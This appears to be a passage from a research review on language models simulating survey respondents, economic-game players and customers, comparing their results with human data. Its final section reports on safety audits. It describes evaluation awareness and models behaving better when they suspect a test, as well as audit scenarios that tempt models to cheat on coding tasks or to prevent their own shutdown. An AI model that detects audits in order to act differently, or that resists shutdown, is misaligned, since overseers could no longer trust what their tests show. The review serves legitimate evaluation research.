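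The same models reproduced the overall split of answers fairly well, particularly when asked for percentages. On a measure where 0 means identical distributions, they scored between 0.011 and 0.023 on the American questions when they gave percentages, and between 0.056 and 0.090 when they gave one answer per simulated person. *SimBench* asks chat models for percentages, so its scores probably overstate how well a simulated sample built one person at a time would match real answers.

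### Exaggerated differences between groups

Simulated answers can match the overall split in a survey and still be badly wrong about the groups within it. Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the variance in answers each demographic trait explains. For confidence in banks, political views explain about 1.5% of the variance among Americans and up to 67% in the models' answers. The share of Americans with "a great deal" of confidence ranges only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories, so a simulation can greatly exaggerate the political divide.

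Lost variation within each group explains only part of this, because the gaps between groups also grew. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered as one person at a time, the median gap was 2.3 times the real one on the American questions and 2.5 times on the international ones. On whether the government should provide for everyone, the gap between people with different levels of education was less than five percentage points among real people and 74 points among simulated ones.

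Sonnet 4.6 identified the wrong group as the most extreme in 50% of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones. These errors would mislead a campaign looking for its most sympathetic audience. Sonnet 4.6 also exaggerated the influence of demographics more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did, so a more capable model is not necessarily a safer choice.

*Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) describes a study by Jahn and colleagues that ran a survey on meat alternatives in three weekly waves, with three human samples and 21 simulated ones from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The simulated samples could become very good at reproducing their own earlier results without becoming as good at reproducing the human ones, so repeating the simulation would not reveal the mismatch.

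### Digital twins

Telling the model more about the person is the obvious remedy if demographics produce stereotyped answers. A digital twin is a simulated participant built from data about one person and meant to answer as that person would. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested twins of 1,784 Americans. Each twin's prompt contained the person's answers to more than 500 questions, including tests of personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job.

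Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) report much better results in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer spent about two hours with each of 1,052 American adults, asking about their life stories and their views on society. The participants also answered the General Social Survey and other questionnaires. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 uses this material to predict answers it has not seen.

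The table compares the two studies. The first two columns show accuracy in the 19 new studies, calculated as 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale's range. For example, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 gets 0.83. The last column shows the share of General Social Survey answers that the model predicted exactly.

| Information about the person | New studies: accuracy | New studies: correlation | General Social Survey: exact answers |
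|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 | – |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.145 | 60.4% |
| Survey answers | 0.748 | 0.197 | 69.3% |
| Interview | – | – | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | – | – | 72.8% |

The twins' accuracy was 0.748, only somewhat better than the 0.629 that random answers would get. Adding hundreds of a person's answers to their demographics barely improved accuracy. It did raise the correlation between people and their twins, but only to about 0.2. The twins' answers also varied less than people's, and their averages were off by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues calculate that asking ten people would give an average with about the same error. Gupta (2026) covered the findings for Science News in September, in *AI agents aren’t ready to replace humans in behavioral research*.

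On the General Social Survey, by contrast, detailed information helped considerably. Demographics alone gave accuracy about one point higher than the 59.3% from always choosing the sample's most common answer. Participants repeated only 79.5% of their own answers two weeks later, and using the interview and surveys together closed about two-thirds of the gap between the demographics-only accuracy and that figure. It also raised the correlation with people's personality scores from 0.73 to 0.86. Park and colleagues also measured eight distortions, including lost variation and exaggerated treatment effects, and the richer prompts reduced most of them by about half.

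Part of the apparent conflict between the two projects comes from how they calculated correlations. Peng and colleagues point out that an earlier version of the interview study correlated each person's answers with their twin's across many questions, whereas their own study calculated correlations across people for each question. If nearly everyone strongly agrees with one statement and strongly disagrees with another, a model that gives those same two answers for everyone will match each person closely across questions without capturing any differences between people.

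The questions differed as well. The General Social Survey covers politics, religion and family, as do the interviews and other survey answers, although Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped too closely. A personality test is much less useful for predicting whether somebody will share a particular article. According to InternetUA's *Цифрові двійники ШІ* (2026), Peng and colleagues also used GPT-4.1, a much older model, so we cannot tell from the two studies how much of the difference comes from the questions and how much from the model.

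Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026) describes HugAgent, a test that separately measures how well models predict people's current beliefs and their reactions to new situations. Models read interviews with 54 people about subjects such as universal healthcare and public surveillance. The best result was 77.6% for current beliefs but only 68.6% for reactions to new situations, while people agreed with their own earlier answers 85.7% of the time. Longer interviews did not reliably improve predictions for new situations. On healthcare, GPT-4o correctly predicted the direction of a change in view 89% of the time, but predicted whether a view would change correctly only 49% of the time.

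The Pew Research Center also tested surveys built from digital twins. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that these surveys estimated public opinion poorly, with particularly large errors for Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that the twins exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look almost universal. More personal data therefore does not guarantee that the stereotypes disappear.

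### Predicting the effect of an experiment

Simulated participants do best at predicting which interventions work. Madden describes a study by Hewitt and colleagues in which GPT-4 predicted the results of many different social science experiments. It predicted whether each intervention would raise or lower the outcome and which would have larger effects, often more reliably than human experts. Some of the experiments were unpublished, so recall of published results cannot fully explain its accuracy. Madden also describes a study in which models predicted the outcomes of economic field experiments, but less reliably when gender, ethnicity or social norms were involved.

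A model can estimate a treatment effect correctly even when the responses it predicts are wrong, if the error is the same with and without the intervention. Ranking effects requires even less accuracy, because a model that doubles every effect will still put ten advertisements in the right order. A researcher could use that order to choose three to test on people.

Simulated effect sizes are less reliable. In the interview study, richer prompts removed only about 46% of the exaggeration in treatment effects, with a wide margin of error. In the comparison of 156 published experiments, models also produced effects where people showed none, so a simulated effect is weak evidence that an intervention works at all.

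*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) shows how much a simulation's accuracy on ranking can differ from its accuracy on size. In October 2026, Wang and Hu tried to replicate Rel-A.I., a study in which 50 people saw the beginning of an AI system's answer and chose either to rely on it or to look the matter up. The answers covered five subjects and expressed strong, moderate or weak confidence. People relied on 83–90% of the confident answers, 50–60% of the moderate ones and 6–15% of the weak ones. The subject mattered much less. When answers were confident, people relied on them 6.8 percentage points more often in college mathematics than in law.

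Qwen2.5 72B ranked the 15 combinations of subject and confidence much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.87. But its reliance rates were off by 31 points on average, and they differed by 53.6 points between mathematics and law. Mistral Small came closest to the human rates, with an average error of 22.5 points. Its estimates of the differences between subjects were off by 8.3 points, compared with 4.6 points for assuming that the subject makes no difference. Wang and Hu estimate that a second study with people would have been off by 3.5 points. Some smaller models gave answers that hardly varied with the situation. The smallest Qwen model never relied on the AI, while Phi 3.5 mini relied on it at least 66% of the time even when the answer expressed serious doubt.

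The original study did not publish individual choices or say which expression of confidence went with which question, so Wang and Hu had to reconstruct the pairings. They also tested only open models from 2024. Newer models may come closer, but a correct ranking alone would not show whether they had.

### Repeated decisions

Unlike people, simulated participants often do not change their behaviour from one decision to the next. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025) tested models on two standard economics tasks. In the newsvendor problem, a seller orders stock before knowing the day's demand. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you.

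Suppose a newspaper costs the seller $1 and sells for $2, unsold copies are worthless, and demand is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100. Ordering 50 every morning gives the highest expected profit. A person might order 60 after selling out and 40 after a slow day. A simulated seller that orders 50 every day could match that person's average order but show none of the adjustment that a researcher studying learning wants to observe.

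Without instructions about risk or examples of human decisions, the models in both tasks followed stable, conservative strategies that differed from what people did. Telling the models how much risk to take made their behavior more human-like but also introduced irregularities. Showing them sequences of real human decisions made them more human-like still. Under every condition, though, their choices varied less from round to round than people's. A simulated sample can therefore understate how much each person's choices vary, as well as how much people differ from one another.

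Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found a similar problem in groups. The study used a benchmark called SILICA to test 12 small open-weight models in five kinds of experiment. In one, four players each receive 20 points per round and decide how many to put into a shared pool. Every point in the pool gives each player 0.4 points, so contributing a point leaves the group 0.6 points better off but the contributor 0.6 points worse off. People contribute about half of their points at the start and around 15% by the tenth round. In the first round, eight of 11 models came within ten percentage points of the human figure. In the last round none did, and seven contributed more than they had at the start.

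Letting players pay to punish one another raises contributions in human groups. In the simulation, it lowered contributions for four of the nine models where Bin Tareaf could make the comparison. A city council that tested fines on these simulated players might reject a policy that works on people.

Models' first moves do not reliably match people's either. Only one of the 12 models matched the average human offer when dividing a sum with another player. *BehaviorBench* (2026) measured how far models' choices were from people's in nine games and tasks, with lower scores meaning a closer match. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 24.6, only slightly better than the tiny Qwen3-4B at 26.9, while DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 16.9. Interviews did not help models match people in economic games. In the study by Park and colleagues, the average error in these games was 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.29 with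 the interview and surveys added, compared with 0.21 for people who played again two weeks later.

### Training towards typical answers

Part of the explanation is the training that turns a language model into an assistant. A base model, which has only learned to continue text, gives some probability to every kind of answer people write. Developers then train it to follow instructions and produce responses that raters like, which rewards it for settling on one good answer. That is useful in an assistant, but a sample of the public should also include unpopular answers.

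Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-trained versions. The training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agree. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement increased, and for questions with two options, the training began to make predictions worse at a split of roughly 76 to 24. A further analysis separated the overall effect into a gain of 6.5 points, probably from following instructions better, and a loss of 1.7 points from narrower answers. Going back to base models would therefore make predictions worse overall.

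Training may also explain which human answers the models fail to reproduce. Models trained to be pleasant and honest are poor at simulating manipulators and conspiracy theorists, which fits the *SimBench* results. The digital twins showed a similar tendency. InternetUA reports that they were more likely than their human counterparts to say that people can be trusted, and more accepting of hiring by algorithm and targeted advertising.

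Thin personas are a separate cause, and the interview study gives the best evidence for this. Park and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers to the same survey questions. The model predicted 62.2% of answers correctly when given only demographics, and 75.2% when given interviews and survey answers. The training was the same, so the extra 13 points came from knowing more about the person. But richer personas did not change the results in economic games, where simulated players stayed closer than people to the choice that earns the most money. A life story may contain little about how someone will divide money with a stranger.

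### Recall of published experiments

The digital-twin study suggests that models sometimes repeat published results instead of responding to the situation. According to InternetUA, the twins reproduced irrational human behaviour only in classic experiments covered in their training data, and were otherwise more rational than people.

Bin Tareaf tested whether models were recalling published results by changing the payoffs of familiar games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Normally both get nothing after a rejection, yet people often turn down offers below about a third. In the altered version, the responder receives 40 points for rejecting. A model maximizing its points should now reject any offer below 40, while one repeating the published result will still accept 37.

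The models' own offers rarely fell in the range where these two strategies differ, so Bin Tareaf gave every model the same fixed series of offers. One model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, moved its boundary to 40. Two others moved theirs part of the way, two moved theirs in the wrong direction, and three did not move theirs at all. Three more showed no clear boundary under the new payoffs. One of them, Qwen3-8B, accepted every offer in all 540 games, including offers of 10 points when it could have had 40.

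Only Qwen3-32B clearly repeated the published result. It had no cutoff between rejecting and accepting offers in the normal game, but under the new payoffs it rejected offers of up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, as a typical person in the original game might. In another altered game, where cooperating was always the better choice, it cooperated for nine rounds and then betrayed its partner in 32% of final rounds. People do betray partners at the end of the standard game, but here betrayal gained nothing. Recall therefore does occur, but failing to respond to the payoffs was more common in these models. Whether a model could name the experiment when asked also did not predict how it behaved.

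Some apparent recall of an experiment's outcome comes from models picking the first option on a list. In another SILICA experiment, 24 agents meet in pairs and gradually settle on a shared name from a list of ten. With five models, the agents agreed from the first interaction because they all saw the names in the same order and picked the first. When each agent got its own shuffled list, the agents still converged on a common name, but they took 75 to 129 interactions instead of 50, the fewest the test could register.

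Small changes in wording or layout affected other results too. Swapping the order of the two actions, with the rules unchanged, lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. In the survey benchmark, reversing the order of the answer options changed about 10% of the Claude models' predictions on the American questions, compared with 1–3% when the same prompt was repeated. A researcher who tests only one version of a prompt cannot tell whether a result comes from the question or from its layout.

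All 12 models in SILICA were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so larger models may respond to payoffs much better. The only model that placed its boundary correctly was also the only one trained to reason step by step. But when two players repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or betray each other, it cooperated in 73% of rounds, compared with an average of 20–50% in studies of people.

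## Simulated and human users tested with the same AI system

Errors in simulated users are harder to trace than errors in simulated survey answers, because a simulated user's message changes what the AI system under test does next. If one agent completes 75% of simulated customers' requests and another completes 60% of human customers' requests, the difference could come from the agents, the requests or the customers. Researchers can rule out the agents and the requests by giving both kinds of customer the same agent, the same requests and the same scoring program. Any difference in success rate that is too large to be chance must then come from the customers.

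τ-bench suits this kind of comparison because the customer is a separate part of the test. A researcher can remove the model that plays the customer, put a person at the keyboard and leave everything else as it was. The comparison shows the combined effect of everything users do differently. It does not show which difference matters most.

### 451 people and 31 simulators

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran all 165 τ-bench tasks with both human and simulated users. They recruited 451 adults in the United States, gave them instructions such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and had them chat with an agent built on GPT-5.2. Three separate groups of people each covered the full set of tasks, producing 495 conversations. This let the researchers measure how closely one group resembled another and use that as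 a human ceiling. Then 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent.

The study compares users' behaviour on four measures, each of which averages several simpler counts. The table gives one count from each.

| Measure | Example | People | A simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Turns of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Information | Order numbers, email addresses and other identifiers per turn | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
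| Clarification | Turns that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Reaction to errors | Turns that change approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

A formula called the Sørensen–Dice coefficient turns each pair of figures into a score from 0 to 100:

similarity = 100 × 2 × smaller figure / (simulator's figure + people's figure)

For short turns, GPT-4o scores 100 × 2 × 1.0 / (1.0 + 29.0), or 6.7. It was polite in 49.0% of turns and people were polite in 15.3%, so its politeness score is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or 47.6. The score depends on the ratio between the two rates, so a simulator that does something twice as often as people gets 66.7 whether the rates are 2% and 1% or 60% and 30%. Rare behaviour therefore counts as much as common behaviour. The score also compares only averages, so it does not measure whether simulated customers differ from one another as much as people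 do.

The User-Sim Index combines the four measures with two others:

index = [style + information + clarification + reaction + 100 × (1 − calibration error) + rating agreement] / 6

Zhou and colleagues calculate the calibration error by sorting the tasks into five levels of difficulty, finding the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and human users at each level, and averaging the gaps. Rating agreement is 100 minus the average difference between the model's and people's ratings of the same conversations, with that difference expressed as a percentage of the rating scale.

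The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged 76.0 across six measures, while people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Its largest shortfall was in communication style, where it scored 45.1 and people scored 87.4. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers, except within the GPT family. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Today's leading models are newer than the 31 tested, but this pattern gives little reason to assume that they would close the gap.

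The simulator with the higher overall index can also be the wrong choice for a particular job. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 61.9, but its calibration error was 0.086, close to the 0.081 between groups of people and lower than DeepSeek's 0.119. The margins of error overlap, but a company that only wants to predict its agent's success rate has no clear reason to prefer DeepSeek.

### Why simulated customers are easier to serve

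In one retail task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When asked for details, the human customer replied "Daiki Johnson 80273", a name and postcode, and later could not identify the order. That conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, took three turns. It gave the name and postcode in a full sentence, said at once that it had forgotten the order number, and later confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in a single message.

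An agent tested only with simulated customers like GPT-4o rarely has to ask for missing information, so a failure to ask goes unnoticed. GPT-4o also writes in polite, complete sentences, which are harder to misread, and it tends to help the agent when something goes wrong. In an airline task where the agent had opened the wrong booking, the human customer replied "Wrong reservation" and repeated it. GPT-4o apologised, asked for help finding the right booking and told the agent to add three bags to the booking it had open.

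The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with one of them. The human figure comes from 495 conversations, so its margin of error is only about four points either way. With the highest-scoring simulator, the agent failed in 22.2% of conversations, a rate 39% lower than the 36.4% with people. The study did not vary disclosure, politeness and complaint separately, so it is not known how much each contributes to the difference.

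Four of the 31 models were specially trained to act as users or to sound human, and the agent did worse with all four than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions. A simulator could therefore match the human success rate by accident, if its cooperativeness helped the agent as much as its mistakes about the task's details hurt it.

### Ratings and automatic rewards

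Zhou and colleagues compared people's ratings of their own conversations with GPT-5.1's ratings of the same conversations. GPT-5.1 rated the experience much more favorably. Its average was 1.11 points higher on whether the agent seemed human-like, which is more than half the range of that three-point scale. It also overestimated people's willingness to use the agent again by 0.83 points on a five-point scale. But it rated task completion slightly lower than people did.

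τ-bench's automatic reward, which mainly checks whether the final database is correct, hardly tracked users' opinions at all. Users judged 70.6% of the conversations it failed to be successful, and they judged 33% of those it passed to be failures or only partial successes. Their ratings of efficiency, human-likeness and overall quality were nearly the same in both groups. One reason is that the reward cannot distinguish a completed request from a correct refusal. It passed 81% of the conversations in which users said that a policy had prevented the request and the agent had explained why.

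The users could also be wrong, because a customer cannot see the shop's database and may leave happy after the agent has put the wrong lamp on the order. Some τ-bench tasks also have known faults. Still, the reward and the survey measure different things, and a business needs both.

### A prompt based on the findings

To make the simulator behave more like a person, Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona prompt that instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. They tested the prompt on 50 tasks.

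| Measure | People | Standard prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite turns | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| Words used in the first two turns | 32.0% | 43.0% | 38.0% |
| Turns that express uncertainty | 6.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Turns that express frustration or other emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Turns that change approach | 12.0% | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
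| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

Politeness and early disclosure moved closer to the human figures, but uncertainty overshot them, and emotion became rarer even though the prompt included an instruction to show frustration. Most of the fall in the index came from its components for calibration and reactions to errors; the latter dropped from 73.6 to 50.1.

The first of those drops is probably less serious than it looks. If each of the 50 conversations had about eight customer turns, the emotion rates would correspond to roughly five turns with the standard prompt and three with the persona prompt, yet that difference lowers the Dice score from 100 to 70. The measure also counts certain words anywhere in the conversation, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake. The rise in calibration error is harder to dismiss. It means that the agent's success rates with simulated users moved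 further from its rates with people, so a prompt that makes a simulator sound more human can also make it a worse test of the agent.

### Four countries and two American dialects

*Lost in Simulation* covers fewer tasks but a wider range of people. The researchers chose 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, three at each of six difficulty levels, and recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each group had about 40 people, and each person completed four tasks with an agent built on GPT-4o.

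Before using any human data, the researchers checked whether the choice of simulator mattered. On all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That spread of nearly nine points could reverse the ranking of two closely matched agents tested with different simulators. Sonnet 4.5 may have seen the tasks in training, so its figure may not reflect only how it played the customer.

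In the United States, the study compared White speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Participants reported their own dialect. The calibration error here is the gap, in percentage points, between the success rate with GPT-4o as the customer and the success rate with people, averaged across the six levels of difficulty.

| Group | Agent's success | Calibration error |
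|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The difference between the American groups remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people over 55 (52.1% against 33.4%), although only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English were in that age group. The agent more often took the right action but got the details wrong for these speakers (39.0% of conversations against 25.2%). The cause is uncertain because dialect and race coincide in this sample and no experiment changed only the wording of the messages.

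An average success rate alone doesn't show how well a simulator matches people. The agent did nearly as well with Indian participants as with young speakers of Standard American English, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant. But the simulator's calibration error was as large for Indian participants as for young speakers of African American Vernacular English, because the simulator mispredicted which tasks would cause trouble.

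Changing the prompt made the simulation more accurate for some groups and less accurate for others. When the researchers told the simulator to use polite phrases sparingly, calibration improved for African American, Indian and Kenyan participants but worsened for speakers of Standard American English and for Nigerians. Giving the simulated user an Indian name and a home in Mumbai reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but the equivalent prompt for Kenya increased the error for Kenyan participants by 8.6 points. A developer whose customers differ in these ways would need human data from each group to know whether a prompt had helped.

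### Overestimates and underestimates

Zhou and colleagues found that simulators mostly make an agent look better than it is. *Lost in Simulation* reports errors in both directions. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded 30.8% of the time with American users. On moderate tasks, it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users and 39.0% of the time with American users.

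The underestimate on hard tasks comes partly from how the researchers defined difficulty. They ran each task five times with GPT-4o as the customer and called a task hardest if the agent failed all five times. On those tasks the simulated success rate is zero by definition, so the human rate can only be equal or higher. If the agent's true success rate on a task were 20% with any customer, it would still fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33), and the task would be classed as hardest. The agent would then appear to do 20 points better with people than with simulated users, even though its true success rate was the same with both. The same effect makes simulated users look too successful on the easiest tasks. Zhou and colleagues largely avoid the problem by defining difficulty as the average success rate across all the simulators.

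The overestimate on moderate tasks is harder to explain this way, because chance should pull success rates towards the overall average, which was close to 50%, and 39.0% is well below that. However, there were only three moderate tasks.

The two studies agree better when results are averaged over all 18 tasks. The simulated average is 50.0%, because the researchers chose equal numbers of tasks at each level of simulated success from 0% to 100%. The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with Americans, so simulation overestimated its success slightly, as in the larger study. The overestimate was almost zero for speakers of Standard American English but more than ten points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The size of the error depends on the customers, the simulator and probably the agent.

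The studies also agree that simulated users are too polite and that conversations with them fail for different reasons than conversations with people. In *Lost in Simulation*, the researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with human users. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the human ones, and the user alone for 40.0% and 62.2%, respectively. A developer who saw only the simulated failures would work on the agent's mistakes in carrying out clear requests, and might never learn how often it fails to notice that a customer has left something out.

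### Human users who were also playing a part

The people in both studies were paid to act as customers. They followed written instructions, had no money at stake and did not own the air purifier. Some of the failures the researchers blamed on users may have come from participants overlooking a line in the instructions, a mistake people returning their own purchases are less likely to make. Real customers may also be angrier, more persistent or quicker to give up. The 63.6% success rate is a better benchmark than any simulator provides, but a shop should not expect the same rate with its own customers.

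Quality control may also have made the human sample more orderly. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5 check whether participants followed their instructions and answered the survey responsibly, and kept only the conversations that passed. One researcher also judged 51 conversations, and GPT-5 rejected six of the 40 that the researcher considered acceptable. If GPT-5 tended to reject careless or uncooperative customers, the true gap between simulators and people is larger than the study reports.

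*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) similarly criticises τ-bench because its simulated users cannot decline the goal they are given, while a real shopper can decide to buy nothing. The paper therefore tests simulators against real purchase outcomes instead of against role-players. It also describes ConvApparel, a Google collection of 4,146 conversations between people and shopping assistants that were either good or deliberately bad. The simulator in the ConvApparel study was told to quit if it became too annoyed, but it still behaved differently from people.

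### User profiles and models trained as users

The evidence is more favourable to simulated users when the aim is to tell good assistants from bad ones. In *SimulatorArena*, 107 people held 909 conversations with nine assistants to solve a mathematics problem or write a document such as an email or a blog post. They chose their own problem or topic, so these conversations are a little closer to ordinary use than a scripted return is. GPT-4o then played the same users, and the researchers compared the assistants' ratings in the two sets of conversations.

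With a basic prompt, GPT-4o wrote about 90 words per message in the mathematics conversations, while people wrote 16. The researchers then added a profile of each user, covering traits such as message length, how the person gave feedback and, for documents, the kind of text they wanted. With these profiles, GPT-4o's messages fell to about 24 words, and the correlation between simulated and human ratings rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for mathematics and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. A simulated mathematics conversation cost about 9 cents, compared with $5.33 for a human one.

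Those correlations are averages over groups of conversations, 27 in each task, so they are weak evidence about any individual user. People's experiences varied a great deal. In 35.3% of pairs who worked on the same mathematics problem with the same assistant, only one person reached the right answer. The profiles also came from the human conversations that the simulator was meant to reproduce. A company testing a new product has no such conversations yet and would have to use profiles from another setting, which might help less.

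The researchers used their best simulators to rank 18 assistants. In conversations about documents, 17 of the 18 scored between 8.82 and 9.10 out of 10, and Phi-3 Medium scored 5.57. Phi-3 Medium was clearly the assistant to avoid, but the order of the other 17 could easily change with another simulator, because the choice of simulator changed success rates by nine points on τ-bench.

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained small models to write the user's side of a conversation. They took 343,951 conversations between people and ChatGPT, had GPT-4o summarise what each user wanted, and trained the models to predict the user's next message. UserLM-8b also learned when to end a conversation. Ordinary assistant models playing the user rarely ended one, and they often slipped out of character. When the assistant said it did not know the answer to a multiple-choice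 question and asked the user for it, GPT-4o in the user's role offered an answer about 61% of the time, compared with about 6% for UserLM-8b. GPT-4o-mini kept to the user's role much better than the more capable GPT-4o, which fits the finding that stronger models are not necessarily better simulators.

A GPT-4o assistant scored 74.6% on programming and mathematics tasks when another copy of GPT-4o simulated the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues regard the lower score as more realistic, but they did not run the same tasks with people. UserLM-8b revealed only about three-quarters of the information in the task and often added its own demands, so the assistant may have scored lower partly because the problem was described inaccurately.

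On τ-bench, UserLM-8b had a User-Sim Index of only 62.0, and it sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. It scored 80.0 on reactions to errors, higher than most of the general models. UserLM-8b is small and learned from short summaries of users' goals, so it may be poorly suited to tasks with long, detailed instructions. Training models as users still seems promising, particularly with larger models, but a lower success rate doesn't prove that a simulated user is more realistic.

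Naous and colleagues recommend simulation for finding faults that affect many kinds of user, and human participants for studying experts or particular groups. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare many agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. If the agents rank the same with people, the researcher can rely on the simulated results for broad comparisons. Researchers still need the success rate measured with people to claim how often customers will succeed.

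### Safety audits with a simulated user

Developers also use simulated users to test whether a model lies, helps with crimes or takes drastic action without permission. One example is Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. Anthropic argues that the range of possible behaviour is now far too large for researchers to test by hand. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, an auditor model runs a conversation with the model under test, and a judge model scores the transcript with a rubric. The auditor plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the tested model tries to use. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditors each ran 181 scenarios and three judges scored every transcript, which gave 1,086 scores for each model tested.

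In an audit, an unrealistic simulated user may also lead the tested model to recognise that the situation is artificial and behave better than it would with a real user. The audit would then overstate the model's safety. Researchers measure this recognition in three main ways. They count how often the model mentions a test in its written reasoning, look for signs of recognition in its internal activity, or show a model one audit and one real conversation and ask which is real. The realism win rate is the share of these pairs in which the model picks the audit as real. It would be 50% if the model could not tell the two apart.

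In behavioural audits, models often recognise that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, the model's internal activity showed it privately considering that it might be in a test. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. But recognition depends a good deal on the test. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), which used a different kind of task, 11 of 15 models mentioned being tested in fewer than 5% of cases under every condition. Counts of written mentions are a minimum, since a model can recognise a test without saying so.

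The simulated user's wording is only one of the signs that a conversation is an audit. In *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little*, having a base model write messages for the auditor raised the opening message's realism win rate from 23% to 47% but did not make whole conversations more convincing. The judge model still detected that the scenarios were harmful and that the user's story developed too neatly, commenting in one case that people in a mental health crisis rarely follow such a tidy storyline.

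Real material helps more in programming tasks. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor genuine system instructions, tool descriptions and code. The average realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8% in scenarios that tempted the model to cheat on a programming task. In a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown, the rate stayed near zero until the researchers rewrote the scenario, and then reached only 19.3%. Unusual situations look like tests even when they are real. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labelled genuine conversations as evaluations, so even a perfect simulated user would not always keep a model from suspecting a test.

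It is less clear whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes conflicting experiments. Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about being tested made models less likely to take covert actions, and Aranguri and Bloom found that it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. Knecht and colleagues added or removed such reasoning in several open models and found little effect on their answers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes another study, by Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed its behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models.

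Attempts to make audits more realistic give similarly mixed results:

- In Anthropic's tests, rewritten scenarios and a filter for implausible messages together cut recognition by a median of 47.3% for Claude models. Rates of misbehaviour stayed broadly similar for most models.
- Real programming material did not significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated, according to Kissane and colleagues.
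- In *Improving audit realism with inference time compute*, a 2026 study with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, the auditor revised each message after criticism from the tested model. This halved recognition and tripled the realism win rate for three of the four models tested, though it stayed below 50%. Concerning behaviour rose slightly in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 and fell slightly in GPT-5.5.

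Such a revision also changes the situation, so a change in behaviour afterwards does not prove that recognition was the cause. When Anthropic placed temptations later in a conversation and surrounded them with routine material, several models took less unrequested action, but researchers who read the transcripts found that some models had missed the temptation. In the study with message revisions, the rise in Claude's misbehaviour may have come from the simulated user applying pressure more gradually and persuasively.

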